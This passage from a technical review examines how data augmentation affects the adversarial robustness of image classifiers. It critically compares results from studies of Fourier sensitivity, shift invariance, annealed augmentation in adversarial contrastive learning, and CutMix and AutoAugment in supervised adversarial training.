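| DeepAug | 0.01% | 91.1% | 98.4% | 52.9% |
| StyleAug | 0% | 91.1% | 99.7% | 83.5% |

On CIFAR-10, AugMix, RandAugment and PixMix, which kept some images near the original, lowered the error. DeepAug and StyleAug, which kept almost none near it, raised the error by more than 13 points. One measure of sharpness followed the same pattern. It was 10.3 without any of the five methods, between 7.3 and 9.2 with the first three, 11.1 with DeepAug and 19.8 with StyleAug. By another measure, however, DeepAug's network was the flattest of all.

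DeepAug is the most informative comparison because its density near the original depends on the dataset. On full-size ImageNet photographs, 3.1% of its images were within a distance of 50 of the original, about as many as for AugMix and far more than for StyleAug (0.08%). Networks trained with DeepAug were slightly more robust than those trained without augmentation on ImageNet, and about 5 points more robust on Tiny ImageNet. But 50 is a loose threshold for "near", since a distance of 0.5 on CIFAR would correspond to only about 3.5 on ImageNet after adjusting for the larger number of pixels.

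Other results do not follow this pattern. PixMix left far fewer images near the original than AugMix did, but produced more robust networks on CIFAR. On Tiny ImageNet, AugMix, RandAugment and PixMix all made the network more vulnerable. In the maximum norm, the attack succeeded more than 98% of the time for every method on every dataset.

Taken literally, the condition also excludes most of these augmentations. An operation with a few random settings, such as an angle and a brightness, can produce only a low-dimensional set of images, while the condition requires it to reach every point of a ball in thousands of dimensions. Adding Gaussian noise would satisfy the condition. The share of images that stay close to the originals is a much weaker property, so the experiments support the theorem less than they support the rule of thumb that an augmentation should leave some images almost unchanged.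 The theory does not cover Mixup, which changes the labels as well as the images.

### Noise and image frequencies

Ford and colleagues noticed that training on Gaussian noise also makes networks worse at recognising foggy and low-contrast images. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) explain this by splitting images into frequencies. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Broad, low-frequency waves carry large areas of light and colour, and narrow, high-frequency waves carry fine detail.

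Photographs contain mostly low frequencies, while Gaussian noise is equally strong at all frequencies. Noise therefore obscures fine detail first, and a network trained on noisy images learns to rely on the broad patterns that remain. Fog and reduced contrast mainly alter those broad patterns, so they do more damage to such a network. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaged over five severities for each corruption.

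| Training | Unmodified | Impulse noise | Fog | Low contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.3% | 54.3% | 90.0% | 82.3% |
| Gaussian noise | 93.7% | 83.1% | 71.9% | 57.0% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 68.8% | 72.6% | 77.0% |
| AutoAugment | 96.9% | 85.6% | 94.6% | 95.3% |

Yin and colleagues tested the explanation by adding one wave pattern at a time. A standard network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Noise training and adversarial training made networks much less sensitive to high frequencies and slightly more sensitive to the lowest. In another test, noise restricted to the lowest frequencies caused less than half as many errors in the standard network as in the noise-trained and adversarially trained networks.

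The explanation works less well for low frequencies. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog, and its accuracy on the heaviest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggest that a network can do without high frequencies but not low ones, because so much of the information in photographs is in the low frequencies.

Their filtering experiments are also relevant to the fragile features that Ilyas and colleagues described. An ImageNet network trained and tested on images containing only the highest frequencies classified more than half of the test images correctly, although people could hardly see anything in them.

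Adversarial perturbations can contain low frequencies as well as high ones. Against the standard network, PGD produced perturbations spread across all frequencies, with proportionally more fine detail than photographs have. Against the adversarially trained network, the perturbations were mostly low-frequency. Removing fine detail, for example by JPEG compression, is therefore not a reliable defence, because an attacker can use the remaining frequencies.

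AutoAugment avoids the trade-off between noise and fog by training the model on a mixture of transformations that an algorithm selected for accuracy on clean images. Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast operations so that the model would not train on the test corruptions. The model's average accuracy over all corruptions was 86%, compared with 77% for standard training. Random corruptions are much easier to withstand than attacks, so this result does not establish robustness to PGD.

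### When ignoring shifts makes attacks easier

Many augmentations teach a network to ignore a change that does not affect the class, such as a small shift. A convolutional network is already largely invariant to shifts because it applies the same filters at every position. Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021), in *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness*, showed that this invariance can make a network more vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. They point out that building shift invariance into a network is similar to training an ordinary network on every shifted copy of each image.

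Their simplest example has two training images of d pixels, one with a white dot (+1) on a grey background (0) and one with a black dot (−1) at the same position. A linear classifier can separate these images with a margin of 2, so an attacker must move an image a distance of 1 to reach the boundary. If the classifier must also give the same answer wherever the dot is, it can use only the sum of all the pixel values, which is +1 for a white dot and −1 for a black one. The margin then falls to 2/√d. In a 32 by 32 image with a white dot, lowering every pixel by about 0.001 brings the sum to zero, a change of length only 0.03.

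A shift-invariant rule can be robust in this example. A classifier could compare the brightest pixel with the darkest and choose the colour that departs further from grey. That rule doesn't depend on the dot's position, and it withstands any perturbation shorter than about 0.7. But Singla and colleagues prove that an infinitely wide convolutional network of a simple type learns the fragile linear rule, and the real convolutional networks they trained were about as fragile. As in the theorems on gradient descent, training finds a fragile rule even though a robust one exists.

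One experiment on MNIST varied the shift invariance of a network with a single convolutional layer by changing the padding around the image. The network gave a randomly shifted digit the same label 18% of the time with no padding and 98% of the time with the most padding. The more invariant networks were less robust to PGD, and larger networks showed a similar pattern. On CIFAR-10, AlexNet, an early convolutional design, gave shifted images the same label 35% of the time, compared with more than 75% for residual networks. AlexNet was less accurate on unmodified images, but its accuracy fell more slowly as the attack grew stronger. Because AlexNet differs from residual networks in many other ways, the padding experiment is better evidence that shift invariance reduces robustness.

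This seems to conflict with the benefit of classical augmentation, which includes small shifts. But residual networks are already invariant to most shifts, so cropping may add little, and classical augmentation also changes colour and orientation. Neither group of researchers measured the effect of shifts alone on a residual network.

Shift invariance can make a network more or less robust, depending on the data. Singla and colleagues built two artificial datasets with 2,000-dimensional inputs and measured the average length of a successful perturbation for a shift-invariant network and an ordinary fully connected one. In the first dataset, the inputs were random perpendicular vectors, and shifting them produced many new directions in which the data varied. With 50 vectors per class, the average length was 0.033 for the shift-invariant network and 0.113 for the fully connected one. In the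 second dataset, the inputs were sine and cosine waves, and every shifted wave was a combination of waves already in the data. The shift-invariant network was more robust on this dataset, with an average length of 0.272 against 0.129.

In a third dataset, Singla and colleagues gave all the vectors in each class a common component, which kept the classes apart however many vectors there were. With a strong common component, going from 50 to 200 vectors per class reduced the required length only from 0.181 to 0.170. Without it, the length fell from 0.106 to 0.060. They tentatively conclude that adding directions of variation harms robustness when it also narrows the margin between the classes.

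## Augmentation strength in contrastive adversarial training

Networks given standard training had almost no robustness at a perturbation budget of 8/255, whatever the augmentation. Adversarially trained networks withstand many such attacks, which makes any harm from augmentation easier to measure. Luo, Wang and Wang (2023), in *Rethinking the Effect of Data Augmentation in Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, studied a form of adversarial training that uses no labels and relies on very strong augmentation. The best earlier method of this kind, adversarial contrastive learning (ACL), had a robust accuracy of 37.62% on CIFAR-10, compared with 46.23% for adversarial training with labels. When there is no attack, training without labels lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point.

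Luo and colleagues argued that the augmentation moves the training images so far from real photographs that robustness learned on the altered images carries over poorly to the test set. Their experiments are the most direct test of the hypothesis for an augmentation gap.

### Why contrastive learning needs strong augmentation

Contrastive learning trains a network to recognise that two altered copies come from the same photograph. In the widely used version by Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, called SimCLR, a program makes two random copies of each of the N images in a batch. A network called the encoder turns each copy into a representation, and a small additional network turns the representation into a vector z. If i and j are copies of the same image, the loss for the pair is

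$$\ell_{i,j}=-\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k\ne i}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau)},$$

where sim is the cosine of the angle between two vectors and τ is a constant. The loss falls when the two copies get similar vectors and when the other 2N − 2 copies in the batch get different ones. After training, one discards the small additional network, freezes the encoder, and fits a linear classifier to its representations of labelled images.

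The task teaches the network little if the two copies are too alike. Two crops of one photograph usually have similar colours, and Chen and colleagues found that colour histograms alone could tell images apart. A network could therefore match the crops without learning anything about objects. Distorting the colours removes this shortcut. When Chen and colleagues raised the strength of colour distortion from one eighth of their usual setting to the full setting, accuracy on ImageNet rose from 59.6% to 63.2%. For a network trained with labels, the same change lowered accuracy from 77.0% to 75.7%.

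Strong augmentation also helps group images by class, although the loss contains no information about which images share a class. *Chaos is a Ladder* (2022) argues that aggressive augmentation makes the altered copies of different cat photographs overlap, so pulling together the copies of each photograph also pulls together photographs of different cats. In the model from *An Augmentation-Aware Theory for Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025), adding colour distortion to cropping halves the smallest distance between copies of different images from the same class when a crop shows only one kind of object. Colour distortion does little without cropping. The paper cites an accuracy of 56.3% for the two together and 18.8% for colour distortion alone.

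Augmentation can be too strong even without an attacker. In *Contrastive Learning with Stronger Augmentations*, Wang and Qi (2021) randomly combined 14 types of distortion and found that simply adding them to contrastive learning lowered its performance. They attribute this to copies too distorted to preserve the identity of the original image.

### Adding an attacker

Contrastive learning alone does not produce robust networks. *An Empirical Study of Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff and Training Efficiency in Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) found that both SimCLR and a related method that uses many image patches were vulnerable without adversarial training.

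In ACL, PGD perturbs the altered copies to raise the contrastive loss, which makes the network give two copies of one photograph dissimilar representations. Training then reduces the loss on these perturbed copies and on unperturbed copies, with equal weight on each. The encoder uses the same weights for perturbed and unperturbed images, but separate normalisation layers. For the main tests, Luo and colleagues froze the encoder and used the normalisation layers for perturbed images. They then fitted a linear classifier on ordinary labelled photographs and attacked the result with AutoAttack.

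### A scale for augmentation strength

Luo and colleagues controlled the strength of augmentation with a single number s between 0 and 1. At s = 1, they crop a random part of each image, as small as a tenth of its area, and enlarge it to full size. On a CIFAR-10 image, the smallest crop is about 10 pixels on a side. They also change the colours of most images and turn some grey. At every setting, they flip half of the images horizontally, and at s = 0 this is the only change.

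| Strength s | Smallest crop, share of area | Largest change in brightness, contrast and saturation | Probability of changing colours | Probability of turning grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | None | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 20% | 40% | 10% |
| 1 | 10% | 40% | 80% | 20% |

A higher scale s makes the colour changes both larger and more frequent, so the experiments cannot show which of the two matters. By comparison, adversarial training with labels normally uses only flips and shifts of a few pixels.

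### Measuring the distribution gap

Luo and colleagues measured the distance between the augmented training images and the unaltered test images with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). The MMD uses a similarity function k, here one that is close to 1 for nearly identical images and falls towards 0 as the distance between their pixels grows. For training images x and x′ and test images y and y′, all drawn at random,

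$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}[k(x,x')]+\mathbb{E}[k(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)].$$

If the two collections have the same distribution, all three averages are equal and the MMD is zero. In a hypothetical example, the average similarity is 0.54 between two training images, 0.50 between two test images, and 0.50 between a training image and a test image. The squared MMD is then 0.54 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.04.

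The full contrastive augmentation produced a gap about six times as large as the usual supervised augmentation did, and the gap shrank as s fell. Luo and colleagues found the same trend when they replaced pixel distance with a perceptual similarity measure based on a trained network.

A small MMD does not guarantee that a network will treat two distributions alike. Luo and colleagues also found a small MMD for training images with adversarial perturbations made against a trained classifier, so adversarial examples can cause many errors while hardly affecting the MMD. The MMD mainly reflects large visible changes, so it can show that strong augmentation shifts the images but not how much harm the shift will do.

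### Overlap between classes

The other measurement was the smallest distance between training images of different classes. If two such images differ by at most 16/255 in every pixel value, an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can make them identical, which makes an error unavoidable.

Unaltered photographs are much further apart. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) found a minimum distance of 0.212, or about 54/255, between CIFAR-10 training images of different classes. They also proved that if a distribution's classes are at least 2r apart, assigning each image to the nearest class gives perfect accuracy under any perturbation up to r. Applying this rule requires knowing every image that can occur in each class, so the proof doesn't show how to train such a classifier.

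Luo and colleagues found that, after the full contrastive augmentation, the minimum distance between images of different classes was close to zero. Some photographs contain completely black or white areas, and a small enough crop of such an area is a blank square, whether the photograph shows a cat or a bird. They argue that adversarial training on such images mixes the classes and distorts the decision boundary. Lowering the augmentation strength s removed the overlap.

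This minimum depends on the single closest pair. Luo and colleagues altered each of the 50,000 training images 50 times, which gives trillions of pairs, and one pair of blank squares is enough to bring the minimum to zero. Yang and colleagues had a similar problem with SVHN, a dataset of house numbers in which one image occurs with more than one label. After they removed three of the 73,257 training examples, the minimum distance was 0.094, which is large enough for a budget of 8/255. Bhagoji and colleagues show with a matching argument that unavoidable errors depend on how many images conflict, which Luo and colleagues do not report.

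Contrastive training also uses no class labels, so it cannot confuse classes the way supervised training can. Two blank squares cropped from different photographs are a problem even if both photographs show cats, because the model is trained to produce different vectors for identical inputs.

### Fixed and annealed strength

Lowering the augmentation strength from 1 to 0.5 raised ACL's robust accuracy from 37.62% to 41.79% but reduced its standard accuracy. Luo and colleagues judged 0.5 to be roughly the best compromise. Weak augmentation leaves the smallest distribution gap, but they concluded that it also harms robustness because the encoder fails to learn useful representations.

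They also varied s in adversarial training with labels, where strong augmentation again reduced performance. Labels tell the network which images belong together, so it does not need augmentation for that purpose. This makes the result easier to interpret as harm from the altered images themselves. (Supervised results with milder or more varied methods, such as CutMix and AutoAugment, belong to the next section.)

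Their remedy, DynACL, starts with strong augmentation and gradually weakens it, a procedure called annealing. For training epoch t out of T = 1,000, the strength is

$$s(t)=1-\left\lfloor\frac{t}{K}\right\rfloor\frac{K}{T},\qquad K=50,$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. The strength falls by 0.05 every 50 epochs, and by this formula the last 50 epochs use s = 0.05. The encoder can thus learn to group images early on and train on nearly unaltered photographs at the end.

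At the same time, DynACL raises the weight of the loss on perturbed copies from 1 towards 5/3 and lowers the weight of the loss on unperturbed copies from 1 towards 1/3. A further version, DynACL++, adds a short post-processing stage that clusters the training images by their representations and uses the clusters as substitute labels for 25 epochs of adversarial training.

The table gives results on CIFAR-10. The last column is robust accuracy divided by standard accuracy.

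| Training | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Correct answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACL, strength 1 | 79.32% | 37.62% | 47% |
| DynACL | 77.41% | 45.04% | 58% |
| DynACL++ | 79.81% | 46.46% | 58% |
| Adversarial training with labels | 84.35% | 46.23% | 55% |

DynACL was less accurate than ACL on unmodified images but much more robust. Ranking the two networks' robustness by the distribution gap at the end of training gives the correct order, which test error would again reverse.

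Contrastive training also avoided robust overfitting. In supervised training, robust accuracy on test images peaked around epoch 100 and eventually fell by 12%, while DynACL's robust accuracy was still rising after 2,000 epochs. ACL's robust accuracy also rose throughout training, so annealing cannot explain the difference.

### How much of the gain comes from annealing

DynACL differs from ACL in several ways, so the gain of 7.42 points does not measure the effect of augmentation alone. Besides changing the loss weights, Luo and colleagues adopted two techniques from other contrastive methods to change how the network compares the copies. These two techniques made little difference to robustness, since DynACL still reached 44.92% without them.

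The loss weights had a larger effect. Luo and colleagues tested them only in networks that also had post-processing.

| Augmentation, followed by post-processing | Loss weights | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Correct answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength 1 (ACL) | Equal | 77.40% | 43.24% | 55.9% |
| Constant strength (DynACL++ variant) | Not stated | 70.83% | 40.76% | 57.5% |
| Annealed | Equal | 77.83% | 44.81% | 57.6% |
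| Annealed | Changing | 79.81% | 46.46% | 58.2% |
| Annealed, but only down to 0.3 | Changing | 80.14% | 45.89% | 57.3% |

With equal loss weights, annealing raised robust accuracy to 44.81%, 4.1 points better than the variant with constant strength but only 1.6 points better than ACL with the same post-processing. Luo and colleagues do not state the constant strength or explain why their two results without annealing differ by 2.5 points. If the constant strength was 1, that variant also had equal loss weights, because the weights depend on the strength. Changing the weights in addition to annealing added another 1.7 points.

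Annealing therefore seems to help on its own, but much less than the headline comparison suggests. The last column of the table weakens the case further, because the network with constant strength and the annealed network with equal weights kept almost exactly the same share of their correct answers under attack. The annealed network had higher robust accuracy than the constant-strength network because it was right more often before the attack. But it did keep 1.7 points more of its correct answers than post-processed ACL.

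The difference between ACL and DynACL was much larger before post-processing, when the share was 47% for ACL and 58% for DynACL. Luo and colleagues did not test annealing without the new weights at that stage. Post-processing alone raised ACL's robust accuracy by 5.62 points, although the encoder had seen only strong augmentation until then. According to the algorithm's description, post-processing uses images without strong augmentation, so it may also close part of the distribution gap. But it also replaces the contrastive task with classification, and either change could explain the gain.

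Stopping the annealing at s = 0.3 lowered robust accuracy by only 0.57 points, even though a crop at that setting can still remove more than a quarter of the image. Most of the benefit of annealing evidently does not require the training images to match the test images closely.

The experiments also do not separate the effect of the distribution gap from that of the overlap between classes, because lowering s reduces both. Discarding crops that are almost uniform in colour would remove much of the overlap and leave the gap nearly unchanged, but Luo and colleagues do not report trying this.

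### A bound based on the distribution gap

Luo and colleagues support their explanation with a theorem that measures the gap by the Wasserstein distance. This is the average cost c(x, x₀) of turning one image of a pair into the other when optimal transport pairs the images of the two distributions. For a network with parameters θ and loss ℓ, they define

$$\phi_\gamma(\theta;x_0)=\sup_x\big\{\ell(\theta;x)-\gamma\,c(x,x_0)\big\}.$$

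This is the highest value an attacker starting from x₀ can achieve for the loss minus γ times the cost.

The main step of the proof follows from this definition, since ℓ(θ; x) is at most φ_γ(θ; x₀) + γc(x, x₀) for any two images. Pair each test image x with an augmented image x₀ in the cheapest way and average over the pairs. If the distance between the two distributions is at most ρ, the result is

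$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}[\ell(\theta;x)]\ \le\ \gamma\rho+\mathbb{E}_{\text{aug}}[\phi_\gamma(\theta;x_0)].$$

The full theorem replaces the average over the augmented distribution with an average over n training images and adds an error term that shrinks as n grows. The inequality then holds with high probability.

The left side is the loss on unmodified test images. If c is a true distance, an attacker who moves every test image by at most ε increases the gap by at most ε. The bound then has γ(ρ + ε) in place of γρ, so shifts caused by augmentation and by an attacker enter it in the same way.

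Luo and colleagues conclude that a very large gap guarantees poor test performance. The theorem does not imply this, because it gives only an upper limit on the loss. Suppose that augmentation brightens every image by the same amount and the network ignores overall brightness. The gap ρ can be large, but the shift does no harm. Annealing reduces the term γρ, but the bound also contains the loss on attacked training images, which could rise or fall. The theorem is consistent with the experiments without establishing the cause. (A bound for generated data comes up with adversarial training on generated images.)

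### Later tests

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Adversarial Invariant Regularization*, downloaded the published encoders and retested them. With a linear classifier on the frozen encoder, they measured a robust accuracy of 37.39% for ACL and 45.05% for DynACL, almost the same as the original figures. They did not repeat the pretraining, so this confirms only the evaluation.

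The advantage nearly disappeared when they trained the whole network adversarially with labels after the contrastive stage. ACL then reached 49.42% and DynACL 50.52%. On CIFAR-100, the difference shrank from 3.5 points with frozen encoders to about half a point. Further adversarial training on labelled images can thus largely reverse any harm that strong augmentation does to the encoder.

Xu and colleagues also tested the frozen CIFAR-10 encoders on images with common corruptions, such as noise and blur. ACL was more accurate than DynACL, by 2.7 points at the mildest severity and 0.3 points at the strongest. The researchers suggest that weak augmentation late in training made DynACL overfit the original training distribution. But ACL was also 2.9 points more accurate on unmodified images. Between unmodified images and the strongest corruptions, ACL's accuracy fell by 15.5 points and DynACL's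 by 12.9, so the comparison is little evidence that annealing made the network more sensitive to corruption.

Results on a larger network cast doubt on the claim that annealing closes the gap between training with and without labels. *ProFeAT* (Addepalli, Dey and Babu, 2024) ran the published DynACL++ code on a wide residual network with about four times as many parameters. DynACL++ reached 45.50% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, slightly lower than on the small network, while TRADES, which uses labels, reached 51.59% on the same wide network. Strong augmentation cannot fully explain the original shortfall if about six points remain after annealing.

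Addepalli and colleagues also found a case where stronger augmentation improved robustness. Their method first trains a teacher network with SimCLR, without attacks. A student network then learns to give outputs similar to the teacher's and to keep its own outputs stable under attack. On CIFAR-100, they compared simple shifts with AutoAugment. They measured robust accuracy with GAMA, an attack that gives results close to AutoAttack's.

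| Teacher's images | Student's images | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts | Shifts | 56.57% | 25.29% |
| AutoAugment | Shifts | 57.28% | 26.14% |
| AutoAugment | AutoAugment | 60.76% | 27.21% |
| Shifts | AutoAugment | 61.05% | 27.41% |

Part of the improvement reflects higher standard accuracy. The student kept 44.7% of its correct answers under attack when both networks used shifts, and 44.9% when the student alone used AutoAugment. In the simpler teacher-student method that Addepalli and colleagues started from, however, the same change raised robust accuracy from 24.66% to 27.13% while standard accuracy stayed at about 53%. The student trained on more heavily altered images therefore also kept a larger share of its correct answers under attack.

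Addepalli and colleagues accept that heavy augmentation can harm adversarial training by shifting the images and making the task harder. They suggest that training without labels needs more varied images, and that this benefit of augmentation can outweigh the harm. Their experiments did not measure the distribution gap, and AutoAugment alters images differently from the extreme crops used in ACL, so the two sets of results need not conflict. But the AutoAugment results do show that stronger augmentation does not always make adversarially trained networks more vulnerable.

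## Augmentation in supervised adversarial training

Adversarial training with labels needs strong augmentation less than contrastive training does, but it might still need augmentation to prevent robust overfitting. In early experiments, augmentations beyond flips and small crops helped little. Less than two years later, other researchers raised robust accuracy by about three points with an augmentation that pastes parts of images together.

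### Robust overfitting and early stopping

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated the CIFAR-10 training of Mądry and colleagues and tracked robust accuracy throughout. Against ten-step PGD with a budget of 8/255, robust accuracy on the test images peaked at 56.8% soon after epoch 100, when the schedule first reduced the learning rate. It fell to 48.6% by the end of training, although robust accuracy on the training images was still rising. The drop was 6.6 points on SVHN, 6.7 on CIFAR-100 and 22.8 on ImageNet, where the budget was 4/255.

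The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means keeping the network from the point in training when its robust accuracy was highest. With early stopping, the original PGD method matched TRADES, a later method that researchers had regarded as a substantial improvement (56.8% against 56.6% robust accuracy). TRADES had already relied on an early checkpoint, and when Rice and colleagues trained it to the end, its robust accuracy fell from 55.9% to 49.4%. They chose the best checkpoints by their accuracy on the test set, so the reported accuracy of those checkpoints is slightly too high.

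Robust overfitting is a kind of poor fit, because the network learns to withstand attacks on its training images better than attacks on new ones. Augmentation should reduce it by varying the training images. Rice and colleagues tried Cutout, Mixup and penalties on large weights. These reduced robust overfitting to varying degrees, but none gave higher robust accuracy than early stopping, and combining them with early stopping helped little further. The one exception was training with additional unlabelled images, which did better at some checkpoints.

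### CutMix with averaged weights

Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, reversed this finding by combining augmentation with weight averaging. While training changes the network's parameters θ, the program also keeps a running average θ′, which it updates after every step:

$$\theta'\leftarrow\tau\theta'+(1-\tau)\theta.$$

With τ = 0.999, the average mainly reflects the last thousand steps, which in these experiments is about ten passes through the CIFAR-10 training images. The network used for testing has the parameters θ′.

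The most successful augmentation was CutMix, which pastes a patch of one image into another and mixes their labels in proportion to area.

CutMix helped only when combined with weight averaging. Without weight averaging, a wide residual network reached a robust accuracy of about 52.5% with CutMix and 53.7% with ordinary padding and cropping, which shifts each image by a few pixels. Weight averaging raised robust accuracy to 57.5% with CutMix and 54.4% with padding and cropping. The table shows results with weight averaging for three networks at a budget of 8/255.

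| Network | Augmentation | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Correct answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Cropping | 83.12% | 50.52% | 60.8% |
| ResNet-18 | CutMix | 80.57% | 52.28% | 64.9% |
| Wide ResNet, 36 million parameters | Cropping | 84.32% | 54.44% | 64.6% |
| Wide ResNet, 36 million parameters | CutMix | 86.09% | 57.50% | 66.8% |
| Wide ResNet, 267 million parameters | Cropping | 86.02% | 57.17% | 66.5% |
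| Wide ResNet, 267 million parameters | CutMix | 87.25% | 60.07% | 68.8% |

The 60.07% was then the best result on CIFAR-10 without additional images. CutMix also increased the share of correct answers that each network kept under attack, so higher standard accuracy does not explain the whole gain. In standard training, CutMix alone had made networks more vulnerable.

Rebuffi and colleagues explain the effect of averaging by comparing it to a vote among snapshots of the network from different moments in training. A vote works best when the snapshots are equally good but make different mistakes. With cropping alone, robust overfitting makes the later snapshots worse, and the average includes them. With CutMix, robust accuracy stayed level late in training, but the network's answers on individual images kept changing. When three snapshots from one run were attacked on 10,000 test images, each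 made on average 888 errors that neither of the others made. Averaging over more steps always helped with CutMix, whereas with cropping the best value of τ was 0.9925, which covers only about 130 steps.

Rebuffi and colleagues note that during robust overfitting, accuracy on unmodified test images keeps improving while robust accuracy falls. Of two snapshots of the same network, the one with lower standard test error can therefore be less robust.

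Even simple cropping has a large effect on robust accuracy. Without augmentation, the 36-million-parameter network reached 42.3%, or 49.7% with weight averaging. Cropping added 11.4 and 4.7 points to these figures, although it moves the training images slightly away from the test images.

### Why Mixup did worse

With weight averaging, CutMix improved on cropping by 3.06 points and Mixup by 0.91. Mixup draws its blending weight from a distribution with a parameter α. A small α makes one of the two pictures almost invisible in most blends, while a large α blends them more evenly. Rebuffi and colleagues found that robust overfitting returned when α was too close to zero and that the network underfitted when α was large. The best value with weight averaging was 0.2, at which the fainter picture contributes less than 10% in about two thirds of the blends.

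By contrast, CutMix and Cutout worked best with patches about 20 pixels on a side, which cover nearly 40% of a CIFAR-10 image, so augmented images apparently don't have to stay close to the originals. Rebuffi and colleagues suggest that augmentation for adversarial training has to preserve low-level features such as edges and textures. A pasted patch leaves these intact except along its border, while a blend disturbs them across the whole image. In support, they report that two RandAugment operations, Posterize (which reduces the number of brightness levels) and Invert (which produces a negative), were harmful.

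### More variety or a closer match

Addepalli, Jain and Babu (2022) proposed a more general account in *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training*. They conjectured that whether augmentation helps depends on how much the more varied training images reduce overfitting, how much the shift between augmented and test images lowers test performance, and whether the network has enough capacity to handle both kinds of image.

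They justify the conjecture with a known inequality for a classifier f that learns from one distribution s and then faces another distribution t:

$$\epsilon_t(f)\ \le\ \epsilon_s(f)+\tfrac12\,d(s,t)+\lambda.$$

Here ε_s and ε_t are the error rates on augmented and test images, d(s,t) measures the shift between them, and λ is the smallest total error that a single network of the given type could have on both distributions. Variety lowers ε_s by improving performance on new augmented images, stronger augmentation raises d(s,t), and a larger network can lower λ. Like the bound of Luo and colleagues for contrastive training, the inequality gives only an upper bound on the error, so it shows that the account is coherent but does not establish it.

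According to Addepalli and colleagues, the shift matters more in adversarial training because attacks widen it. A photograph and a recoloured copy may have similar representations in a network's deeper layers, but their pixel values differ greatly. Attacks change pixel values, so the perturbations of the recoloured copy differ even more from those at test time. Adversarial training is also harder than standard training and uses more of the network's capacity. This fits the results for CutMix, which raised both accuracies on the wide networks but lowered standard accuracy by 2.55 points on the small one.

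To measure the effect of the shift, they trained networks adversarially on CIFAR-10 with either base augmentation (flips and crops) or AutoAugment, which adds colour changes and distortions. They tested each network on unaltered and AutoAugmented test images, using the strong attack GAMA.

| Network | Trained with | Unaltered images: standard accuracy | Unaltered images: robust accuracy | AutoAugmented images: standard accuracy | AutoAugmented images: robust accuracy |
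|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Base | 82.41% | 50.00% | 63.79% | 37.07% |
| ResNet-18 | AutoAugment | 82.54% | 48.11% | 76.40% | 43.22% |
| Wide ResNet | Base | 86.71% | 55.58% | 68.24% | 40.83% |
| Wide ResNet | AutoAugment | 86.80% | 53.99% | 82.64% | 48.98% |

On unaltered images, AutoAugment left standard accuracy almost unchanged but lowered robust accuracy by 1.6 to 1.9 points. This is some of the clearest evidence that an augmentation gap can harm robustness, because a difference in test error cannot explain the drop. However, the drop is small given how much AutoAugment changes the images.

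On AutoAugmented images, the networks trained on such images had much higher robust accuracy, by 6 to 8 points. But they did not keep a larger share of their correct answers. The ResNet-18 trained with AutoAugment kept 56.6% of them under attack, and the one trained with base augmentation kept 58.1%. Matching the training distribution to the test images made the network right more often, without making its correct answers harder to overturn. (The comparison is not entirely fair, since the base network probably got only the easier images right.)

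Addepalli and colleagues' remedy, DAJAT, trains on both kinds of image at once. It makes one copy of each photograph with base augmentation and, in the recommended version, two with AutoAugment, then attacks each copy separately. All copies share the network's main weights, but each kind of image has its own normalisation layers, which rescale the activations to suit it. An additional loss term penalises differences between the network's outputs for the copies. At test time, every image passes through the normalisation layers for base augmentation.

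In a wide network trained this way, the two sets of normalisation parameters differed in an early layer but were similar in a deep one. This is consistent with the view that AutoAugment shifts low-level statistics and leaves higher-level content mostly unchanged. Addepalli and colleagues report that DAJAT balances standard and robust accuracy better than existing methods with the same network designs, with the largest gains where training images are scarce. This success casts doubt on the idea that useful augmentations must preserve low-level features. But DAJAT combines several changes, so its success does not show that closing the shift mattered most.

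### Hardness and diversity

A stronger augmentation usually makes images both more varied and more difficult. Li and Spratling (2023), in *Data Augmentation Alone Can Improve Adversarial Training*, separated these two effects. They call an augmentation hard if it makes images easier to attack. They measure hardness by taking a network trained adversarially on unaltered images and comparing its robust accuracy on ordinary and augmented test images. The measure adapts one from *Affinity and Diversity* (2020), a study of augmentation in standard training. Hardness is therefore a kind of distribution gap, but unlike the pixel-based distance used for contrastive training, it reflects only changes that affect robustness.

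Li and Spratling adjusted the strength of 12 operations, such as rotation and changes of contrast, to matching levels of hardness (up to seven for most of them). To keep diversity constant, they applied each operation in only one way. For example, Cutout always removed the same part of the image. Greater hardness consistently reduced robust overfitting, but its effect on the two accuracies went through three phases:

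- At low hardness, standard and robust accuracy both rose, though only for some operations.
- At moderate hardness, standard accuracy fell while robust accuracy continued to rise.
- At high hardness, both fell, even though there was less robust overfitting than before.

They attribute the decline to underfitting, since the network no longer has the capacity to fit the altered images. The point at which it begins depends strongly on the network's size. *AROID* (2023), which learns a separate augmentation policy for each image, builds on the same idea and recommends adapting hardness to the model and the training setup.

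Li and Spratling varied diversity while holding hardness roughly constant, by drawing the operation for each image from a pool of up to ten. As the pool grew, robust overfitting shrank and standard and robust accuracy both rose. Allowing Cutout and a new cropping method to act anywhere in the image had the same effect. They also varied the strength of each operation around a fixed average, which improved standard accuracy for almost all operations but robust accuracy for only three.

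In these results, the hypothesis about an augmentation gap holds only up to a limit that depends on the network. Training on images further from the test distribution improved robustness and reduced standard accuracy up to that limit, but harmed both beyond it. Greater diversity also widens the range of training images, but it was almost always beneficial in these experiments.

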